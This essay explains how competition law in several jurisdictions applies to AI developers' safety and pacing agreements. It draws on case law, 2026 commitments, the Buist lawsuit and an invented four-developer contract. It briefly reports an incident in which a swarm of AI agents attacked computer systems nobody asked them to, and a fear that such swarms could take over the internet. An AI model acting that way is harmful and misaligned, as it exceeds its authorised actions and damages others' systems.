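# Extraterritorial competition law and cross-border AI safety agreements

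## Competition law and the limits of territory

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, protects rivalry between companies by restricting agreements between competitors, abuses of market power and some mergers. Every large economy has its own version, and most apply it to conduct abroad that has a strong enough link with their home market. Lawyers call this extraterritorial application.

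Extraterritorial competition law matters to AI developers because several proposals for making AI safer require competitors to cooperate. An AI safety agreement is any understanding, written or not, between competing AI developers about testing, disclosure, release or pace of development for safety reasons. A pacing agreement is an AI safety agreement that limits how fast the parties improve or release models. Companies could sign such an agreement in California, with the US government's encouragement, and still have to defend it under EU, UK or Chinese competition law. The running example is the four-developer agreement, an invented case in which four US companies agree to share reports of safety incidents (the incident clause), run common tests (the testing clause), delay some releases (the release clause) and slow training (the training clause).

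### Why agreements between rivals are suspect

A company that faces real competition does not know what its rivals will charge or launch next, and this uncertainty pushes it to cut prices and improve its products before they do. An agreement between rivals removes some of that uncertainty. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a study of how EU law would treat fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies, explains why authorities worry more about agreements between competitors than about those between a supplier and its reseller. When one competitor raises its prices, the others may benefit, so each has a reason to encourage the rest to compete less hard. A reseller wants its supplier to compete harder, because the supplier's product is its input.

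AI developers have the same incentive. If one lab holds back a model for six months, its rivals probably sell more during that time, whether or not the model was dangerous. An authority reviewing a pacing agreement therefore sees four companies promising one another to ship less, as they would in a cartel, and cannot easily check their motive.

Advocates of cooperation reply that rivalry in this industry is itself doing damage. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a race to the bottom in which labs sacrifice safety for the next product. That may well be right, but an authority would have to accept that less competition would leave the public better off, and competition law presumes the opposite. Hua and Belfield also regard responsible development as something AI companies already compete on, so a common safety standard could remove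 that competition while it restrains the race to the bottom.

### What counts as an agreement

According to Hua and Belfield, an agreement under EU law requires a "meeting of minds" between at least two companies to behave in a particular way. Its form matters very little, since otherwise companies could escape the law by writing nothing down. Gentlemen's agreements, simple understandings and "protocols" have all qualified. The law also covers concerted practices, in which companies reach no agreement as such but "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". An agreement can exist even if the parties never carry it out, so a promise to pause when a future model crosses a danger threshold could count from the day the parties make it.

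Felstead analyses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers would stop work on models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities. A lab that pauses under public pressure, without any express or implied understanding with anyone else, is unlikely to meet the US requirement of a "contract, combination or conspiracy". Labs that negotiate a contract to pause together plainly meet it.

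A harder case is a public proposal followed by public acceptance. Suppose the head of one developer announces that it will stop training above a certain size if three named rivals do the same, and within a week each rival announces that it will, without any of them meeting or signing anything. This still looks like an agreement, because a meeting of minds does not require secrecy or paper, and the press releases would make it easy to prove. The condition is the most damaging part, since a company that meant to pause anyway would not have needed it. The developers could answer that each was speaking to the public and that any company may watch its rivals and adapt to what they do. That answer would be much stronger from a developer that set its own threshold, did not mention rivals, and kept to the threshold when they continued training above it.

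OpenAI's charter contains a statement on the border between a unilateral commitment and an agreement. Its "Assist Clause" commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a promise only to stop competing might pass as unilateral. A promise to assist is harder to treat that way because the other project would presumably have to consent, and the charter refers to "case-by-case agreements".

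### Four prohibitions

Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by their associations and concerted practices if they may affect trade between member states and their "object or effect" is to prevent, restrict or distort competition inside the EU's internal market. An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, which can include a non-profit. The article's examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A release clause limits supply and a training clause limits technical development, so both readily fit this wording. Prohibited agreements are automatically void unless they qualify for the exemption in Article 101(3).

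The United Kingdom's equivalent is the Chapter I prohibition in section 2 of the *Competition Act 1998*. It follows the EU text closely, including the example about technical development, but protects competition and trade within the UK. Since 1 January 2025 the section has contained two alternative territorial tests. If the parties implemented the agreement in the UK, or intended to, it need only be capable of affecting UK trade. Otherwise, it must be likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on that trade.

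China's Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 2008 and amended in 2022, prohibits "monopoly agreements", meaning agreements, decisions or other concerted practices that eliminate or restrict competition. The main types it names for competitors are fixing prices, limiting output or sales, dividing markets, joint boycotts, and restricting the purchase of new technology or the development of new technology and products. The last of these fits a clause restricting AI training as closely as anything in the EU text does. The law extends to conduct outside China that eliminates or restricts competition on the Chinese market. Its exemptions cover technical improvement and public-interest aims such as environmental protection and disaster relief, but they do not name AI safety.

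Section 1 of the US *Sherman Act* of 1890 is the oldest and least detailed of the four. It outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between US states or with other countries. Taking part is a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison for individuals. The section lists no examples and contains no written exemption. US courts fill in the details, as Felstead describes. They usually condemn naked price fixing, market division and output restriction outright, under the per se rule. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys-general and private plaintiffs can all enforce the law.

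### Object and effect

Under EU law, an agreement can breach competition rules by its "object or effect". It restricts competition by object when it is harmful enough by nature that the authority need not analyse its effects. Where the object is unclear, the authority must assess the agreement's actual or likely effects on the market, which takes more evidence and usually more time. Hua and Belfield list the typical by-object agreements between competitors: price fixing, limits on output or sales, payments to delay the launch of competing products, and exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about what a competitor will do. They add that AI poses a particular difficulty, because an effects analysis may need a defined market, and the product market is hard to define when products change quickly or do not exist yet.

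Competition law would probably not treat all the clauses of the four-developer agreement the same way. The release and training clauses are the most open to challenge. Rivals learn little about a developer's commercial plans from an incident report that describes a vulnerability, but a lot from one that reveals the abilities and launch date of an unreleased model. Common tests look like ordinary standard-setting, which calls for an analysis of effects unless the parties use the tests to coordinate something else.

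US courts have treated agreements to restrict supply like agreements on price, because when sellers withdraw a substantial part of the supply from a market, the price of the rest tends to rise. Limits on innovation can be worse for buyers. Under a price cartel, anyone willing to pay more can still buy the product, but an agreement not to develop something may mean that the product never appears, and nobody can measure the loss afterwards.

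Under EU law, an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also pursues legitimate aims. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held this in 2008 when it considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut excess capacity in a struggling industry. A developer would therefore have limited room to argue that a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe has only safety as its object. The safety aim would instead be considered under the exemption, where the parties carry the burden of proof.

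US law is slightly less clear about which standard applies. Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they lack experience with a type of arrangement, and no US court has much experience with coordinated pauses in AI training. The choice of standard matters a great deal because a per se violation cannot be justified, whereas an EU restriction by object can, at least in theory, qualify for exemption.

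### From territory to effects

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers. The American Law Institute's draft Fourth Restatement of foreign relations law, summarised in The ALI Adviser, uses the same division. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules that apply to given people or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of a state's courts or tribunals to decide a case. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, for example by searching an office or seizing money. These powers have different limits. Even when a state may make a rule about conduct abroad, it may not send officials there to enforce it.

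The classic statement of that difference comes from a case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkish authorities arrested the *Lotus*'s officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, when the ship reached Constantinople, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France and Turkey took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to show a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

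In 1927 the Court sided with Turkey, on the casting vote of the Court's president. Its judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, holds that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without a rule permitting it. But international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their own laws in their own courts to acts done abroad. The Court also treated the Turkish ship as if it were Turkish territory, so the collision's effects counted as occurring in Turkey. The *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* objects to the idea that under international law "every door is open unless it is closed". Many lawyers since have shared Loder's discomfort, and in practice states that regulate conduct abroad usually point to some link with their own territory or people.

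In competition law that link became economic effect, first in the United States. In *American Banana* (1909) the Supreme Court had refused to apply the Sherman Act to acts in Central America, reasoning that the law of the place where an act happens generally decides whether it is lawful. But courts had for some time applied the Act abroad where American corporations were involved, as John Raymond points out in *A New Look at the Jurisdiction in ALCOA* (published online in 2017).

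The decisive case, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*, involved a foreign cartel. In 1931 French, German, Swiss, British and Canadian aluminium producers set up a Swiss company, the "Alliance", which fixed a production quota for each of them. In 1936 they replaced the fixed quotas with royalties that rose as a member exceeded its allowance, and agreed that shipments to the United States would count toward that allowance. The Second Circuit held that the 1936 agreement broke the Sherman Act. Judge Learned Hand treated it as settled law that a state may hold even people who owe it no allegiance liable for conduct abroad that has consequences at home which the state condemns. He required both that the parties intended to affect US imports and that the agreement actually affected them.

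Hand's treatment of proof is the part of *Alcoa* most relevant to AI. Imports had risen under the 1936 agreement, from an average of about 15 million pounds to about 33 million, though their ratio to domestic production had fallen from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent. The Second Circuit drew no conclusion from either figure. Once the government had shown intent, the court required the Canadian company to prove that the agreement had not affected imports. It reasoned in part that a general restraint on production will, other things being equal, affect all markets evenly. A training clause is such a restraint, since it slows the development of a model that every country would have received. *Alcoa* would also help the developers in one respect, because Hand assumed that Congress did not mean to cover foreign agreements whose repercussions in the United States were unintended. He reasoned that almost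 any cut in supply abroad has some repercussions there.

Effects-based jurisdiction, a state's claim to regulate conduct abroad because of its effects on the state's own market, spread from there. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* accepts jurisdiction over conduct abroad that "has or is intended to have substantial effect" at home, subject to further limits. The passage of the Fourth Restatement that appears in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page from an open legal casebook, mentions only conduct that has such an effect. The U.S. Congress has also limited the Sherman Act, which now covers conduct involving foreign trade other than imports only if it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on US domestic or import trade, or on the trade of a US exporter. The EU courts first asked in *Wood Pulp* (1988) whether companies had implemented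 the agreement in the EU, then accepted a qualified effects test in *Intel* (2017).

### Reach, illegality and enforcement

People who say that EU law "applies" to an AI safety agreement may mean that the law covers the agreement, that the agreement breaks the law, or that somebody will pay a penalty. Whether the law covers the agreement is a matter of jurisdiction to prescribe, which depends on the link with the territory. Whether the agreement is illegal depends on its terms and their effect on competition. Whether a penalty can be collected depends on jurisdiction to enforce, and in practice on whether the company has assets, staff or customers within the authority's power.

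Whether a competition law applies to an agreement, whether the agreement breaks that law, and whether a fine can be collected are separate questions. EU law might apply to an incident clause whose reports go to European staff but not prohibit it. A Chinese authority might find that a training clause harms the Chinese market and fine a company that has no assets in China from which to collect. Some consequences don't depend on collecting a fine. Because a prohibited agreement is void, a developer that kept its side of a training clause might be unable to enforce it in a European court against a rival that broke it.

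An agreement that falls within a jurisdiction's competition law and restricts competition may still be legal if it qualifies for exemption. Article 101(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* sets four conditions, all of which must be met. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; give consumers a fair share of the benefit; impose only indispensable restrictions; and not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question. Section 9 of the *Competition Act 1998* repeats these conditions for the UK and likewise puts the burden of proof on the companies.

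Indispensability may be the easiest condition for the four developers to argue. Hua and Belfield explain that parties must show why they could not achieve the same result alone, and the case for a pacing agreement is that a lab which slows down alone gets overtaken. Evidence will be harder to provide, because parties have to substantiate the benefit, its likelihood and its size, and it is not obvious how anyone would do that when the benefit is preventing a disaster. If the four are also the leading suppliers, the last condition could defeat the release and training clauses however strong the safety case is.

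Restrictions on competition can also be justified in the public interest outside the exemption. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice allowed a professional rule for lawyers that restricted competition because the body that adopted it could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the profession. Hua and Belfield mention this reasoning as a possible way for an agreement to fall outside Article 101(1), but caution that the rule had a public-law character, which a private pact lacks. The Court has since limited this justification, holding in *European Superleague* (2023) that it does not cover restrictions by object.

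UK ministers can act more directly, by excluding agreements from the Chapter I prohibition on public policy grounds. According to the notes to the *Competition Act 1998*, they did so for groceries and health services during the coronavirus pandemic in 2020 and for carbon dioxide supplies in 2021. Such an order could protect a pacing agreement in the UK, but it would not bind the EU or Chinese authorities.

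## Describing the agreement: what AI developers and governments have agreed

To apply these laws to an AI safety agreement, one must first establish who promised what to whom, where, and whether a government took part. This is hard with AI developers' commitments, because some are signed documents and others are social media posts. A US court may soon have to decide whether one set of public statements amounts to an agreement.

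### Commitments before September 2026

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of the most capable ("frontier") models. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Information about capabilities is the most commercially sensitive of the three.

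Sixteen companies, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korean governments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The commitments are at most a weak pacing agreement, because each company sets its own threshold. One developer could reach its threshold and stop while the other fifteen carried on.

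The push to slow down together came partly from the labs' own staff. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over a thousand lab employees signed a letter in July 2026 calling for some way to pace development. The signatories included senior employees of several leading labs. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. An employee petition doesn't usually commit employers to anything, and this one asked for government action, but it is still evidence that people inside the labs believed a lab would find it very hard to slow down alone.

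On 3 and 4 August, the White House reviewed a voluntary testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Companies can submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before its public release. Each company seems to deal with the government rather than with its rivals, so the framework involves much less coordination between competitors than a shared test would.

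### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

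Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access close to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
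3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Democratic coordination is the step that would require an agreement between competitors, and because it would limit progress, that agreement would be a pacing agreement. Amodei wrote that pacing meant only taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not halting training. That softens the proposal but probably doesn't change its legal character, because the agreement would still limit development.

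Amodei knew this was legally awkward. In a passage that Huamani quotes, he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the discussions between labs "or at least" enabled them. Officials could stay out of the talks if the government issued "a narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. An antitrust waiver is a government's commitment, by promise or statute, not to apply its own competition law to specified conduct. It permits the conduct but does not require it. The request is also narrower than the plan, because a waiver for conversations about pace would not obviously cover an agreement to limit it.

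The request went to only one government. Constantin observes that Amodei did not mention Europe, although the EU's AI Act already covers much of what he described. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to test them adversarially, assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Constantin's criticism is fair for the part of the essay about testing and reporting, but less convincing for the part about pace, because those duties apply to each developer separately and don't set a common limit on pace.

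Amodei also argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Fear of losing that advantage helps explain why labs don't slow down alone. But a competition authority might object that a cartel also lets its members cut output without losing ground to one another. Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the plan, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but the leading company has an obvious reason to like an arrangement under which nobody speeds up.

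Three rivals replied publicly the day the essay appeared: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which some reports still call xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Huamani describes all three as agreeing with the proposals. Altman welcomed the idea of a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", but he did not think OpenAI had to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting "the work of providing this confidence".

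*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates Altman's remark about not waiting to two days after the essay. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. For a competition lawyer, Lehane's is probably the most important of these public statements, because several weeks of joint work means that the companies had been in contact, while executives can praise a rival's essay without having spoken to the rival. The statement doesn't show what the companies discussed, and they may have been comparing test methods, which would be much easier to defend than comparing training plans.

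### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, came on 18 September, six days after the essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers.

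The plaintiffs allege that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the rate at which they improve competing products. Their theory of harm is that a subscription is worth less if the model behind it improves more slowly than it would have under competition. This resembles an ordinary complaint about restricted output, except that the companies allegedly restricted the quality of future models rather than the number of goods on sale. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves without first going to Congress. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. US courts have long allowed competitors to lobby the government together, even for measures that would reduce competition.

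Stan points out that the plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between for-profit companies would make AI more dangerous. This disagreement about safety policy may not affect the outcome, because US courts applying section 1 mainly consider how a restraint affects competition and have been reluctant to accept that competition itself is unsafe.

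The complaint's evidence is unusual. The plaintiffs rely on press reports and named executives' public statements, with no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also use the July staff letter to argue that the coordination began months earlier.

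The plaintiffs put particular weight on the waiver. They argue that none exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency compelled the conduct. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. Treating the request as an admission seems unfair, since companies also seek legal certainty about plans that turn out to be lawful. OpenAI's decision not to wait is harder to defend, though its lawyers may have advised that safety talks need no exemption.

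To survive a motion to dismiss, the subscribers must state facts that make an agreement plausible. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself, because each may have reached the same decision alone. The subscribers have more evidence than that against at least three of the defendants, because Lehane said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He did not name SpaceXAI, so the case against it seems to rest mostly on Musk's public support.

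The content of the alleged agreement may be a bigger problem for the plaintiffs than its form. None of the quoted statements contains a cap, a date or a promise to hold back a particular model. A court could accept that the companies reached some understanding and still ask what it obliged them to do. Harm will also be hard to prove. The plaintiffs sued less than a week after the exchange they treat as the core of the agreement, and they would have to show how good the models would have been without it.

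The plaintiffs want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times any loss they prove). No ruling in the case appears to have been published as of early December 2026, so the agreement remains an allegation. The proposed class covers only the United States, but the defendants sell the same subscriptions in Europe, and a competition authority in Brussels or London could examine the same public statements.

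### The White House Accord

Amodei's request for a waiver found little support in Washington. President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give the largest AI companies an antitrust exemption. On 29 September the White House instead produced a voluntary pact called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

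The Accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. All four *Buist* defendants therefore signed a joint safety document eleven days after the lawsuit.

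It mainly sets out four layers of control. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess it. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

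None of the four layers requires a company to know what its rivals are doing, and none limits how fast it may train or release models. The signatories also agreed to hold regular meetings to work out common safety standards and good practice. A competition authority would look most closely at these meetings, because they also give rivals an opportunity to discuss launch dates.

The Accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open later laws or regulations. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, a signatory, called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility"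 for safety. The lack of legal force does not by itself protect the companies under EU law.

### From a pact to a law

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed US legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI with no human check), and pacing. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had voluntarily taken first steps towards the rest of the framework, which it hoped to formalise over time. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

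Amodei also changed how he described his earlier plan. In September, democratic coordination meant that frontier companies would coordinate with one another. In November, he described the same step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He did not explain the change, and it may have had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The difference matters legally because, if a statute limits the pace of development, each developer can obey it without needing a promise from its rivals.

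The period before such a statute would be riskier. If three competitors announced that they would also follow Anthropic's draft framework, on the understanding that all four companies would do so, they would all again be in the position the *Buist* plaintiffs describe.

### Sorting the commitments

The table below sorts these commitments and proposals by origin and by what they cover. A dash means there is no significant provision of that kind.

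| Commitment or proposal | Origin | Information | Testing | Release | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023; sharing agreement 2025) | Companies alone | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities | Shared good practice | – | – |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies, convened by governments | Each company publishes its framework | Each company assesses its own models | Each company's own threshold | Each company's own threshold |
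| Staff letter (July 2026) | Employees, addressed to government | – | – | – | Asks for a slower pace |
| US testing framework (August 2026) | Companies, convened by a government | – | Government tests | Up to 30 days' access before release | – |
| Amodei's coordination step (September 2026) | Companies alone, with a request for a waiver | – | Common safety standards | – | Limits on the rate of progress |
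| US–China hotline (September 2026) | Between governments | Incident reports | – | – | – |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Companies, convened by a government | Regular meetings on standards | Internal and outside checks | – | Monitoring, but no limit |
| Amodei's legislative outline (November 2026) | One company, addressed to government | – | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators | – | Speed limits and pacing |

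The documents that companies have signed mostly concern information and testing. The Seoul commitments go furthest on release and training, but they let each company set its own thresholds. A common limit on pace appears only in proposals, unless the *Buist* plaintiffs are right that four companies have already accepted one. Competition law treats this kind of clause most severely, and there is less evidence of a real agreement on it than on any other kind.

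The origin of an agreement matters because competition law applies to companies, not to states acting as states. The hotline that the White House took steps to establish with China in September is between two governments, so it raises no question under Article 101. The Accord is different because, although a president signed it, six competitors or potential competitors also made promises in it. When companies reach an agreement at a meeting convened by a government, the legal consequences depend on whether the government required the agreement, encouraged it or only hosted the meeting.

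### The four-developer agreement

None of the real examples contains every kind of clause in a definite form, which is why an invented one is useful. In the four-developer agreement, four competing US companies sign a written contract in San Francisco. No government signs it. The contract has four operative clauses:

- **Incident clause:** each party tells the other three about dangerous behaviour that it observes in its own models, such as an agent breaking into outside computer systems.
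- **Testing clause:** every party runs the same safety test on a new model before release.
- **Release clause:** no party may release a new model anywhere in the world until an outside evaluator confirms that it has passed the test.
- **Training clause:** each party limits the yearly growth of its training compute, the amount of computation it uses to train models, to an agreed rate.

The incident clause is close to what the Frontier Model Forum's members have promised. The testing clause is the sort of standard that meetings under the Accord could produce. Under the testing clause alone, a developer could fail the test and release the model anyway. Under the release clause, a developer cannot sell a model until it passes, so the evaluator's speed becomes commercially important. If the evaluator needs three months, customers in every country wait three months, even for models that turn out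 to be safe.

The training clause slows every party down, and it also tends to preserve their ranking on the day of signature. Suppose the agreed rate lets each party double its training compute every year, and one party starts with 100 units and another with 50. After two years they may use 400 and 200. The smaller party can never catch up in compute while the larger one uses its full allowance, even if it finds an investor willing to pay for much more. It could still overtake its rival with better algorithms or data, but a competition authority would want to know who proposed the rate.

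For simplicity, the four parties are the same size. Each has yearly sales of €4 billion in the EU and €40 billion worldwide, so the EU accounts for only a tenth of its sales. But together they hold 80% of the EU market, with €16 billion of its €20 billion in yearly sales. Other companies sell the remaining €4 billion.

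## Checking whether the agreement is implemented in the EU

EU competition law can apply to the four developers' contract even though they signed it in San Francisco and none of them is a European company. Under the implementation test, which comes from the Wood Pulp case, the EU has jurisdiction over an agreement that the parties put into effect in the EU, wherever they made it.

### The wood pulp producers

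In 1981 paper manufacturers in the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, bought about 6.1 million tonnes of bleached sulphate pulp on the open market, while mills inside the Community produced barely 0.7 million. Most of the rest came from Canada, the United States, Sweden and Finland. Producers announced their prices every quarter, and the announcements matched for years at a time. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 1984* (1984) found that they had coordinated both their announced prices and the prices they charged. It also found that some had exchanged sensitive price information and banned customers from exporting or reselling the pulp.

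The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, addressed its decision to 43 companies and associations, all based outside the Community at the time. It fined 36 of them between 50,000 and 500,000 ECU each, for a total of 4.125 million ECU. (The ECU was a unit of account that the euro later replaced one for one.) Most of the producers had their fines substantially reduced because they promised to change their behaviour, for example by no longer announcing prices on a quarterly schedule.

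The European Commission based its jurisdiction mainly on the coordination's effects within the Community. The coordination covered about two-thirds of pulp shipments to the Community and some 60% of consumption there, and the Commission concluded that its effect on prices was substantial, intended and direct. Producers from Finland, the United States and Canada challenged this in court, arguing that international law did not let the Community regulate conduct abroad merely because of its economic effects there. They also cited a 1972 case about dyestuffs, in which the Court of Justice had applied Community law to a foreign parent company through its subsidiaries in the Community, without adopting an effects doctrine.

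*Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*, divides an infringement into two elements, the formation of an agreement and its implementation. The European Court of Justice reasoned that if jurisdiction depended on where an agreement was formed, companies could avoid the law by meeting abroad. It concluded that "the decisive factor is therefore the place where it is implemented." The producers had implemented their agreement in the Community by selling pulp to customers there at coordinated prices. The Court upheld jurisdiction over them, which it regarded as ordinary territorial jurisdiction, without deciding whether effects alone would have been enough.

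The Court added that it made no difference whether the producers used subsidiaries, agents, sub-agents or branches to deal with their customers. This went well beyond the dyestuffs case. If the law had required a local presence, a producer could have escaped jurisdiction by closing its European office and taking orders by telex. Likewise, a US developer that closes its Dublin office but keeps selling subscriptions in Ireland remains under EU jurisdiction. An EU subsidiary can still help the Commission because, as Hua and Belfield explain, a parent company outside the EU can be liable for an infringement its subsidiary commits inside the EU.

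The European Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision for one party, KEA, a US association of pulp exporters that had been fined 50,000 ECU. KEA recommended prices to its members but did not make, sell or distribute pulp. The court annulled the decision because KEA's recommendations were indistinguishable from its members' own pricing agreements, and it had played no separate role in implementing those agreements. The annulment did not help the members, whose argument from US export law also failed.

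An industry body that only hosts the four developers' meetings would resemble KEA. The outside evaluator in the release clause would not, because a model can go on sale only once the evaluator gives its confirmation. The evaluator also couldn't use the defence that it sells no models, because in 2015 the Court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped to run cartels in products it did not sell.

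The Commission won on jurisdiction but still lost much of the case. In the second judgment in the dispute, *A Ahlstrom Osakeyhtio and others v Commission* (1993), the European Court of Justice annulled the central finding that the producers had coordinated their announced prices. Parallel prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation, and the Court accepted that the way the pulp market worked could explain them. It also annulled the finding on the prices actually charged, for a procedural reason. The Commission's statement of objections (the document that sets out its charges) was not clear enough, according to the headnotes on Lexploria, a legal database. The Court therefore set aside most of the fines, but it upheld part of the finding against the export and resale bans.

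The 1993 judgment would help developers that paused at about the same time without a contract, because they could argue that each had seen the same alarming test results. The four developers have a written agreement, so they can't use this defence.

### Sales to EU customers

Reduced to what an assessor can check, the *Wood Pulp* test comes to two questions:

1. Do the parties sell directly to customers in the EU?
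2. Do the agreed terms govern those sales?

An Advocate General is a member of the Court who advises the judges before they rule. In his opinion as Advocate General in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission*, Wahl (2016) considers it beyond doubt that EU competition law applies to conduct implemented in the EU. He gives "implement" its ordinary meaning, to carry out or put into effect. One essential element of the conduct has to take place in the EU, but the rest can happen elsewhere.

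The Court developed the test for shipments of wood pulp, so it can only be applied to AI by analogy. Many business customers use a model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Suppose an insurer in Munich buys API access from a developer in San Francisco, and the model runs on servers in Virginia. The servers' location probably matters no more than the location of the pulp mills did, because the developer has competed for and won an order from a customer in the EU.

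A consumer subscription is an even easier case, because the developer is selling directly into the EU when someone in Lyon pays €20 a month for a chatbot. It shouldn't matter whether the contract names the US parent or an Irish subsidiary as the seller.

Cloud resale is less certain to satisfy the test. A developer may license its model to a cloud company in Seattle, which offers it to customers in Europe. Intel argued that only direct sales into the EU could satisfy the test. Wahl thought that indirect sales could also count, depending on the circumstances. One factor is whether the cartel member and the company that sells in the EU belong to the same economic entity or have other corporate or structural links.

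By that standard, a developer that sells through its own group's cloud business is in much the same position as one that sells directly. A developer that sells through an unrelated reseller has a better argument that it isn't implementing the agreement in the EU, but the argument is weaker if the developer decides when the reseller may launch each model in Europe. The argument would rarely help a large developer, since most also sell directly.

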